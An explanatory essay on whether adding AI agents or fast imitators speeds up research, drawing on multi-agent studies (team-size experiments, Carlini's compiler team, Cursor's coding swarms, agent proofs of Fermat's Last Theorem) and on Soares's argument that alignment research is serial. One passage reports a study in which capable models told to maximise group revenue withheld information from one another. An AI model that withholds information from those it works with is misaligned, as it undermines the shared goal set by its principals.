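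His most general suggestion was to have the tree of copies find its own method. The top copy asks what approach the group should take, then asks other copies to carry it out. With more labour, the group can examine more approaches, or ask how best to search for one. A group stuck on the textbook exercise might decide to work through the earlier chapters first and record what it learns. But one of the copies still has to recognise a promising approach within 15 minutes, without the background the exercise assumes.

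## When does adding more agents stop helping?

When a group splits a problem, its members have to agree on who does what, share what they learn and combine their results. This coordination work grows with the size of the group, and if it grows faster than the output, each new member eventually slows the group down. The size at which that happens depends on the task and on how the group organises itself. Since 2025, researchers have looked for this limit in teams of two to a thousand agents.

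### Where the cost comes from

A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten members have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950. Most groups use only some of them. But suppose that everybody has to keep everybody else informed, and that each link takes up a share c of both members' working time. The group's output, measured in full-time members, is then

n × [1 − c(n − 1)].

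Suppose each member of a group spends a fraction c of the working day talking to every other member. A newcomer to a group of n then loses cn of their own day and takes c from each of their n colleagues, so the group gains 1 − 2cn days of work per day. This gain reaches zero when n = 1/(2c). If talking to each colleague takes 1% of the day, or about five minutes, the group should stop growing at about 50 members.

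| Members | Possible links | Output, if each link takes 1% of both members' time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.0 |

Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If one manager can look after 20 people, a thousand workers need 50 managers, three senior managers and one director. Managers then make up about 5% of the staff, and there are 1,053 links between people instead of the half a million there would be if everybody talked to everybody.

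The saving comes with a loss of information, because managers have to summarise. Suppose a worker discovers that a database stores dates in American order, fixes the problem and reports "some trouble with dates, now solved". A colleague in another department who is about to use the same database needed to know about the date order, which the summary left out. A message between two workers at opposite ends of this organisation passes through five managers. If each manager passes on 90% of the important information they receive, 59% of the original reaches the second worker.

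Members can also get in each other's way without communicating. Two programmers who edit the same file have to reconcile their versions, and two who don't know about each other may both write the same function.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who would otherwise be working on it. Somebody has to divide the remaining work again, although some steps can't be divided, and the larger team has more lines of communication to maintain.

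If six programmers have 12 person-months of work left, they need two months to finish. If the deadline is in a month and a half, their manager might hire two more people, since eight could finish in time. But if each newcomer needs a month of full-time teaching from one of the original six, only four people make progress in the first month, and eight person-months of work remain. The full team finishes these in the second month, exactly when the original six would have finished. If dividing the work again and keeping 28 pairs of people coordinated instead of 15 adds one person-month of work, the project ends about four days later than it would have without the new staff.

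Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. On a project with two years left, new programmers would easily make up for a month spent teaching them. For large projects, he advised organising programmers like a surgical team, with one person doing the critical work and specialists supporting them, so that only a few people need to agree on the design.

### The same amount of thinking, divided among several agents

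Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single language-model agent with four kinds of team under controlled conditions. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated directly with each other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. They tested all five arrangements with nine models on four sets of tasks and eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations.

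Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a larger team had less thinking time per agent. The table shows each team's result relative to the single agent's. For example, +81% in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
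| Web research | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The financial questions suited a team because they could be split into parts that hardly depended on each other. One agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stones into place and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, and messages about the other two used up the budget.

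Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, working together lowered the success rate by 0.3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how coordination failures multiply through a team's work. In the logs of what each agent wrote, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors measure extra work caused by failures, not wrong final answers. When the researchers counted failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification factor didn't significantly predict a team's success on its own. An orchestrator that checks work probably does help, but these figures don't show that it makes a team four times as reliable. Independent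 agents did so badly partly because the experiment deliberately left out any way of picking the best of their answers.

Teams usually didn't help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the result for 94% of the combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. But the statistical term that tests it most directly, which combines the single agent's success with team size, was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for having only six task sets. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design rather than a universal principle.

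The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in results. A simpler one that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring coordination in detail barely improved the fit. The full formula is better at ranking designs than at predicting their exact results, and it picked the best design in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

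Across the designs, the number of turns in a discussion grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. Kim and colleagues concluded that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. In a separate test of teams of up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

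The study's main limitation for the imitation proposal is its fixed budget. A company that adds a thousand imitators also adds the chips to run them, so each one can think as long as before. The tasks were also short, averaging about 4,800 tokens, or around 3,600 words. On a job that short, explaining the work to a colleague can easily take longer than doing it. The models date from 2025, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each.

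### Cheapest per agent at eight

A more recent study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), tested a wider range of team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents. The teams built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The agents had fixed roles, including product manager, architect and engineer, and all ran on the same model, Kimi K2. As teams grew, the average number of tokens per agent fell at first, reached its lowest point near eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose.

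This measures tokens used per agent, not quality or speed, and it doesn't show that eight is the best team size. The total number of tokens used for each application kept rising as the team grew. Suppose one agent needs 10,000 tokens to build a shop, and eight agents need 5,000 each. Each agent uses half as many tokens, but the team uses four times as many in total. Whether eight agents are worth using depends on how much sooner they finish and how much better the shop is. The rise in tokens per agent beyond eight is more informative, because it means each agent in a large team was using more tokens for the same job.

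Wu and colleagues then built a team on Brooks's surgical model, with a coordinator at the centre and little direct contact between the specialists. The team completed 84% of the required functions, against 51% for an older multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. It completed slightly more than the coding agent Claude Code (86% against 82%) with about the same number of tokens, but took a third longer. Even a well-organised team adds little on jobs that a single capable agent can finish in under three minutes.

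### Sixteen agents and one bug

A team can save more time on a large project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C that could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a very simple organisation, with no manager and no messages between agents. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that merged their changes forced the second to choose another.

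This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were still failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

When the sixteen agents reached the Linux kernel, a single enormous program, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. They achieved no more than one agent would have, because there was only one next step to work on.

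Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the agent could give more of the files back to GCC until it found the one that caused the failure. An agent can find one bad file among a thousand in about ten rounds by halving the set of suspect files each time. Different agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

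After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three families of processor. It still relied on GCC for one small stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, so the limit at that stage seems to have been the ability of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than the number of agents.

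A person had to work out how to divide the kernel, and his solution needed a finished compiler to compare with. Researchers working on an unsolved problem have no finished answer to substitute for most of their work while they look for the mistake in the rest.

### Twenty agents that did the work of three

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had similar trouble with a larger team of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company's engineers tried to coordinate agents of equal rank. The agents shared a file that listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and others crashed while holding it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting.

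Amdahl's law explains why extra agents couldn't help. If an agent needs the lock for 40% of the time a task takes, a team of any size can finish tasks at most 2.5 times as fast as one agent.

The engineers next let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if another agent had changed the file since it was read. This removed the queue, but the agents began to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole program work.

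Dividing the agents into different roles solved most of this. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could appoint more planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, completed it without consulting other workers and handed in the result. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because the other agents ended up waiting for it.

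With this arrangement, hundreds of agents spent almost a week writing a web browser and produced more than a million lines of code. The number of lines is weak evidence of success. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected flaws. Critics also said the project relied on existing open-source software for the hardest parts.

### The same models, better organised

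Later in 2026, Cursor compared its old system for organising agents with a new one. Agents under both systems had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. The score came from millions of test queries that the agents never saw. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that across four combinations of models, each limited to four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85% and the old one between 11% and 77%. Given more time, every team under the new system reached 100%.

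The runs with the model Grok 4.5 show where the old team's effort went.

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Stopped before two hours | Four hours |
| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components in the program | 54, three of them for the same purpose | 9 |

The old team saved its work about 70 times as often as the new one, but most of that activity was agents undoing or colliding with each other's changes. With another combination of models, both teams eventually passed every test, but the old team used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, compared with the new team's 9,908.

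Cursor made many changes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Planners now make design decisions themselves, and no two of them may decide the same question. They record these decisions in shared documents, which the code references. When two changes conflict, a neutral third agent combines them, because workers had tended to overwrite the other's change or give up their own. If a file becomes too large, the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it up. The agents also maintain a short guide that every new agent reads at the start.

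Cursor was testing its own product, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The old and new teams ran on the same models, so a team's limit doesn't depend only on the agents in it. A badly organised team may stop improving at a size that a better organised one can easily pass.

The new teams also saved money by mixing models. The cheapest run, in which an expensive model planned and a cheap one carried out the tasks, cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for using one expensive model for everything. A workforce made only of copies of one skilled person would miss this saving, unless developers also trained cheaper imitators for the simpler work.

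### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest teams of agents so far have worked on formalisation, which means rewriting human mathematics in Lean or a similar language. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Meta formalised a graduate textbook of about 500 pages in one week, using a total of 30,000 agents (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*). Most of the rules the agents followed come from ordinary software companies. Each agent made one small change, two kinds of reviewer examined it, and it could enter the shared code only if everything still compiled. The work cost around $100,000, which the researchers estimate is no more than a human team's salaries for the same job.

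Their bottleneck was the queue for adding finished changes, which could handle only one at a time. About 3,300 agents successfully added their work, or one every three minutes for a week. While a change waited, others went in ahead of it, and it might no longer fit when its turn came. If so, the agent had to repair it and rejoin the queue. More provers would only have lengthened this queue. The researchers point out that software projects commonly handle this by testing changes in batches and splitting up a batch only when it fails.

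In September 2026, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional directions from a researcher. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the statements and their dependencies. Any agent could look up what was ready to prove next, so no agent had to remember the whole plan.

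Two months later, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the team had neither the special platform nor directions from a researcher. The agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first project, and their proof was a seventh as long.

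So a team at least ten times as large finished about nine times as fast. This nearly proportional speedup overstates the benefit of adding agents, since the larger team also had a newer model, a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The milestones matter most, because deciding what to prove along the way is a large part of dividing the work, and the first project had shown that this route leads to the theorem.

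The agents also seem to have had plenty of spare time, judging by the token count. A third of the original six billion tokens is about two billion, or two million per agent. Over 28.7 hours, that is 19 tokens per second for each agent, while Artificial Analysis measured 62 for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1. Waiting for Lean to check proofs probably explains part of the difference, and idle helpers may explain more of it. A few hundred agents might have finished almost as soon.

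Even so, the experiment rules out a general limit of three, eight or fifty agents. A thousand agents can finish one result together in little more than a day when the goal divides into many statements and a computer checks each one.

### Which costs do copies escape?

Hiring is the easiest burden to remove. Operators can start an AI copy in moments and stop it when its task is done, whereas a company has to recruit people and keep them busy.

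Much of the training disappears too, because a copy starts with all the skills of the person it imitates, though it still has to learn about the project. Carlini found that agents who started with no memory of earlier work spent a lot of time orienting themselves, so he told them to keep detailed notes for each other. An operator who can copy an imitator's memory could avoid this delay by duplicating one that already knows the project. In the late software project, two duplicated programmers would be useful from the first morning, and the team would miss its deadline only by the time lost to dividing the work and to the extra links. But the duplicates' memories begin to differ as soon as they start on separate tasks, and after a week each knows things that the others don't.

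Copies might also avoid the rivalry that makes colleagues hide mistakes or hoard information, as Wei Dai argued in his exchange with Wentworth. But a shared instruction is not enough to make agents cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which eight language models were told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and a small reward for sharing improved their results. An imitation of a generous colleague might do better than these models, since developers would be copying the habit of sharing too.

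Being alike can even make agents waste more work. Carlini's agents usually took what seemed to be the next most obvious problem, and copies of one person will tend to agree on which problem that is. If 16 agents each picked one of 100 tasks at random, there would be a 72% chance that at least two picked the same one. If they all judged the tasks in the same way, all 16 would pick the same one. A list of claimed tasks easily prevents this, but only when the job has already been divided into tasks. It doesn't help when 16 copies separately arrive at the same design or overlook the same flaw in it. Cursor deals with shared oversights by having different models review the work, which a team of identical copies can't do.

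Copies that run ten times as fast read messages ten times as fast but also write ten times as many, so the share of their time spent on coordination doesn't fall. Any shared tool that doesn't speed up too becomes the bottleneck. Cursor's first browser team made about 1,000 changes an hour. The newer system makes 1,000 a second at its busiest, and the company had to write its own software to track them because the standard tools couldn't keep up.

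The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to understand what colleagues have found, which varies widely between subjects. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, any agent can use it after reading its statement, which may be only a line long, without trusting the author or studying the proof. In most other kinds of research, a finding comes with doubts, exceptions and half-formed reasons that a colleague needs to know before building on it. If a thousand copies each write five pages of such findings a day, and each has time to read a hundred, every copy reads 2% of the group's findings and relies on summaries for the rest.

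## Can insight be reached in parallel, or only step by step?

A group can reorganise itself to spend less time on messages, but it can't shorten a step that one person has to think through from beginning to end, because nobody else can start on the second half. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in 2022 that alignment research contains long steps of this kind.

In his toy model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 unbroken years. Those pieces are serial work, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, so adding a second researcher to a piece wouldn't shorten it.

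| Researchers | Time to finish at human speed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 25 years |

With forty researchers, four take the long pieces and the other 36 do five short pieces each, so they all finish in year 25. Adding more researchers wouldn't make the project finish sooner. Soares was worried about how much time is left before AGI. If AGI is 26 years away, the project has one year to spare, and work that brings AGI two years closer makes the project finish a year too late, even if that work also completes all 900 years of parallel research.

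The numbers are only illustrative. Soares considers the study of an existing AI mostly parallel, since many people could examine different parts of it. He thinks theory is mostly serial, especially the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. His examples of such serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He doubts that a field makes advances like these unless someone withdraws for several years to rework its ideas.

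Einstein and Grothendieck both had a lot of help. Einstein had his first idea for general relativity in 1907 and reached the final equations in November 1915. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces, which other mathematicians had worked out decades earlier for their own reasons. Grothendieck ran a seminar near Paris through the 1960s, where colleagues and students wrote thousands of pages of his programme with him. One aim was to prove a set of conjectures that André Weil had stated in 1949. Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne published the proof of the last one in 1974. Even so, it's hard to see how ten times as much help would have made either man ten times faster.

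### The same pieces at fifty times the speed

Extra copies can't shorten a 25-year piece, but faster ones can. If an imitator works 50 times as fast as a human, including the nights and weekends it works through, a piece that is all thinking takes six months. Forty imitators at this speed would finish Soares's entire project in the same six months. Greenblatt and Lifland assume ten H100 chips for each researcher at fifty times human speed, so 400 chips would be enough.

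By Amdahl's law, the result is much worse if part of each piece has to wait for the outside world.

| Speed-up factor | All thinking | 1% waiting | 10% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 50 | 6 months | 9 months | nearly 3 years |
| 1,000 | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |

How long a theorist has to wait to test an idea depends on what others have already observed. Einstein could test his equations at once against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century, but an alignment theorist may have to wait until someone builds the AI systems needed for the test.

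Chips that can run many copies of a model may be unable to run any of them quickly. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* considers a model that produces 100 tokens to do what a human researcher does in one second. The computers that trained it can generate about 20 million tokens a second in total but only about 50 per copy, so they can run 400,000 copies, each at half human speed. In Soares's model, only 184 of those copies could be useful at once, and the four with long pieces would need more than eleven years even if they never stopped. At the 1,000 tokens per second that some smaller models now reach, a copy would work at ten times human speed and finish a long piece in seven months, if 100 of its tokens were still worth one second of a researcher's work.

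All these figures depend on the imitator continuing to learn, but Cohen withdrew his suggestion that imitators could pick up new skills from a textbook. If they can't, an imitator run for 25 years would end up only about as skilled as when it started.

### Researchers who don't stack

In a companion post, Soares argued that strong alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction, guided by an intuition the others lack. Adding Wentworth doesn't speed up Yudkowsky or Christiano. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues can perhaps double a leader's speed, but Soares had tried several ways to get leaders to work in one direction together, and all had failed. He doesn't blame the researchers, because the space of ideas is very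 large and few people have an intuition good enough to guide them through any part of it.

He compares the problem to Napoleon's, who might have won his wars if he could have been everywhere at once, but never found other generals with his spark. The comparison favours imitators, because a copy of Napoleon would have his spark, and a copy of a research leader would have that leader's intuitions. One commenter with academic experience put the chance that two competent researchers see a new problem the same way, and also get on well, at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Two copies of one person would at least start out seeing it the same way. So adding copies might help where adding different leaders doesn't, although the copies would also share every mistake, and the part of the leader's work that has to be done step by step would be just as long.

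### Many bets, each with a minimum time

Soares uses a second toy model to show how parallel work can fail to save time. In it, every leader's direction would succeed, but only after 30 years, so the first success comes 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join.

Several readers thought this misdescribed research. They replied that most directions lead nowhere and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so adding researchers makes it more likely that at least one is on a good path. Soares accepted that paths differ in length and that extra people help a little.

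We can put both views into one model. Suppose each path takes at least five years, plus an extra stretch that averages 25 years and is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has already lasted. If N leaders follow independent paths, the average time until the first one succeeds is

5 + 25/N years.

One leader needs 30 years, five need 10, and 25 need 6. Adding more leaders never brings the time below five years. Speed shortens that five-year minimum as well as the rest, so 25 imitators running at fifty times human speed would have their first success in about six weeks. They would have to imitate different people, though, because 25 copies of one leader would probably start down the same path and might do little better than one.

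Another reader pointed out that trying more research directions can be worth more than it would be if their value followed a bell curve. If a few directions are far more valuable than the rest, the best of a hundred may be about ten times as good as the best of ten. He still agreed that each direction needs a minimum amount of time. A third reader suggested funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and expecting about 1% of them to succeed. At that rate, the chance that all of a hundred teams would fail is still more than one in three.

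Christiano doubts that safety research is harder to parallelise than other research. A critic of Soares similarly noted that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster in wartime, when governments assign more people to it. A defender replied that engineering can make use of many people only once somebody knows roughly what to build, and that nobody knows this yet for alignment. If so, the serial work comes first, and most of a large workforce of imitators would have little to do until it was finished.

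### A new generation of minds

Soares also believes something stronger, which speed alone doesn't answer. He thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that their founders rarely see past them. Progress then depends on a younger generation that has learned the techniques but can still look at the problem in a new way. Newton and Leibniz, for example, founded calculus in the seventeenth century on infinitely small quantities that nobody could define properly, and mathematicians didn't replace these with the modern definition of a limit until the nineteenth. If alignment needs three such rounds of 25 years each, it will take 75 years.

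An AI running at fifty times human speed could do 75 years of work in 18 months, but fast copies of one researcher would all belong to the same generation. Operators could restart a copy from the state it was in before it learned the field and teach it only the results that had held up. This new student would have no loyalty to the old concepts, but it would have the same temperament and earlier education. Operators could also have the AI imitate younger people, but it would need real people to imitate. If a fast group invented a new framework this spring, nobody would have grown up with it, and developers would have to wait about twenty years to record someone who had.

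The history of science only partly supports this view. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he found the first full version of quantum mechanics in 1925, but Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he found the second a few months later. In 2019, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published a more systematic test, based on the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field.

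That explanation is encouraging for imitators, because it is about who feels free to speak. An organisation of copies could assign some of them to attack the prevailing framework, and no copy has a career to protect. An 8% rise also suggests that established leaders slow their fields without stopping them. However, the study counts published papers, and a count could easily miss the rare conceptual changes that concern Soares.

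### What mathematics proves about serial problems

Computer scientists have a precise theory of which computations extra processors can speed up. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI, starting with the example of sudoku. In an easy sudoku, many blanks have an obvious answer, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on others. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more people.

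The exact definition uses circuits built in layers of simple logic gates, where all the gates in a layer work at the same time. A problem is parallel if such circuits can solve it with a total width that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, N, and a number of layers that grows no faster than some fixed power of log N. For an input of a million symbols, log N is about 20, so a circuit with (log N)² layers would need around 400 layers, while a step-by-step calculation might need a million steps. Liu and colleagues call any problem outside this class inherently serial.

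The problems in P (those solvable in polynomial time) that are most likely to be serial are the P-complete ones. A problem in P is P-complete if an efficient parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates for a given set of inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, since each gate needs the outputs of the gates that feed it. If anybody found a fast parallel method for this problem, every problem in P would have one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this is unproven, so Liu and colleagues have to assume it.

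P-complete problems can look very simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells, each on or off, with eight rules that determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Yet it can simulate any computer, so predicting the row many steps ahead is, in general, as hard to shortcut as running an arbitrary program. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can also simulate any computer.

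The hypothesis is that many important problems in AI, including reasoning and planning, need more serial computing, and that more parallel computing can't replace it. Liu and colleagues cite several experiments in support. On four sets of mathematics problems, one longer chain of reasoning gave better results than a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. On PhD-level science questions, longer reasoning kept improving results after voting had stopped helping. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096.

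These results are a good reason to prefer a few fast imitators to many slow ones when a problem requires a long chain of steps. They are weaker evidence about organised groups, because copies that only vote never build on each other's work.

The theory also doesn't show that scientific insight is inherently serial. In the circuit value problem, the whole diagram is given and only has to be followed, whereas a researcher has to search for it. Using more copies can shorten a search, because they can guess complete chains of steps and check all the steps in a chain at once. But Liu and colleagues point out that the number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With two choices at each step, a large enough workforce could make the roughly one million guesses needed for a chain of 20 steps, but no workforce could make the roughly 10^30 needed for a chain of 100.

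The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a general problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most cases people meet in practice may have a parallel solution, or at least a good approximate one. Finding such shortcuts is a large part of science. For example, astronomers can use the theory of orbits to get a good answer for the date of an eclipse a century from now almost directly, without simulating the sky second by second. We also can't infer from a complexity class whether alignment contains a step that takes 25 years or 25 days. Even the school mathematics problems that Liu and colleagues give as a likely example of problems that must be solved step by step need only a few steps each.

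### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics together in public. He proposed looking for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns in high-dimensional grids. The only known proof used advanced methods from another field. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. He found the work far easier than research on his own. The project shows that people can reach an insight together, but not how much faster a large group is, because a few participants did most of the work and nobody knows how long Gowers would have needed alone.

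A later Polymath project shows more clearly what a group adds. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. His method could give a much lower bound, and a Polymath group set out to find one. The argument had three parts that people could improve separately: estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, a sieve that used those estimates, and a search for tightly packed patterns of numbers. Within a few months the group had lowered the bound to 4,680.

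Then James Maynard, a young researcher working alone, found a better sieve and reduced the bound to 600. Terence Tao independently had the same idea at about the same time. A second Polymath round combined Maynard's method with the group's earlier work and reached 246 by April 2014.

So the two largest advances came from individuals, and the group worked out how far each could go. Two people discovered the second advance within weeks of each other, which suggests that with enough people looking, somebody would have found it soon. More people would probably have shortened the wait for Maynard's idea, but it's much less clear that they would have shortened the years Zhang spent on his.

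Sometimes the missing step lies outside the project. A Polymath group began work on the Erdős discrepancy problem in 2010 and eventually stalled. Tao solved it in 2015 by combining a simplification the group had found with a new theorem by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. His proof needed the group's work, but that work went unused until someone proved a theorem the participants hadn't known they needed.

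### What more researchers have added in the past

Economists who study growth usually assume that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. In a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the rate of new ideas is proportional to

L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles progress. If it's 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times faster, because some of them duplicate what others are doing.

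Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum's 1993 review of patent studies found values from 0.1 to 0.6. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used 1 for their main results and 0.75 as an alternative. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that fifty times as many staff would give three times as much useful labour, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.28.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.28 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
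|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 times faster | 3.2 times faster | 5.6 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 7 times faster | 32 times faster | 178 times faster |
| 1,000,000 times | 48 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 32,000 times faster |

The last two rows go far beyond the data, which mostly cover much smaller changes. The formula also has no minimum time, so it implies that enough researchers could finish any project in an afternoon. Because this rules out Soares's four long pieces by assumption, the estimates can't refute him. They do suggest that, over the range economists have observed, adding people has kept making research faster, though each idea has taken more work.

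λ could be higher for copies than for human scientists, because a company can run ten times as many copies without any loss of ability, whereas a country that hires ten times as many scientists has to accept weaker ones. It could also be lower, because copies are more likely to have the same idea at the same time. Running each researcher ten times faster avoids that problem, since it adds no one who could duplicate another's work.

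A team's size may also affect the kind of work it produces. In a 2019 study, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans used citations to measure how disruptive more than 65 million papers, patents and software products were. A paper has probably changed the direction of its field if later works cite it without citing the earlier papers it built on, and has probably extended existing work if they cite both. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams produced more work that extended existing ideas. This may be partly because scientists form large teams for projects whose goal is already clear, such as building a detector, so splitting up a large team wouldn't necessarily make its members more original. Still, the finding gives some reason to arrange a million AIs that imitate skilled humans into many small groups if the goal is to produce new concepts.

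### Thirty-two well-known problems in six months

If any research needs long serial thought, work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics should. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a half-life of about 100 years for conjectures notable enough to appear on Wikipedia. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about one in 290 of them in six months.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year brought four. The two lists differ, and the easiest problems on a list tend to go first, so the rate may not last. Even so, it is roughly seventy times the earlier pace.

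Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the average result in OpenAI's October run used 1 to 20 million tokens. Speaking that much text aloud would take a person between two working weeks and ten working months. That budget is too small for a very long chain of thought or a very large team. This is strong evidence against the idea that a problem which has occupied people for decades must take decades.

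Much of the serial work had presumably been done already. A mathematician spends decades learning the field, while these models had learned most of its literature before they were given the problem. New results could also be used in other proofs without waiting for publication. One October paper is about whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The new proof avoids that step and relies on two other results from the same release.

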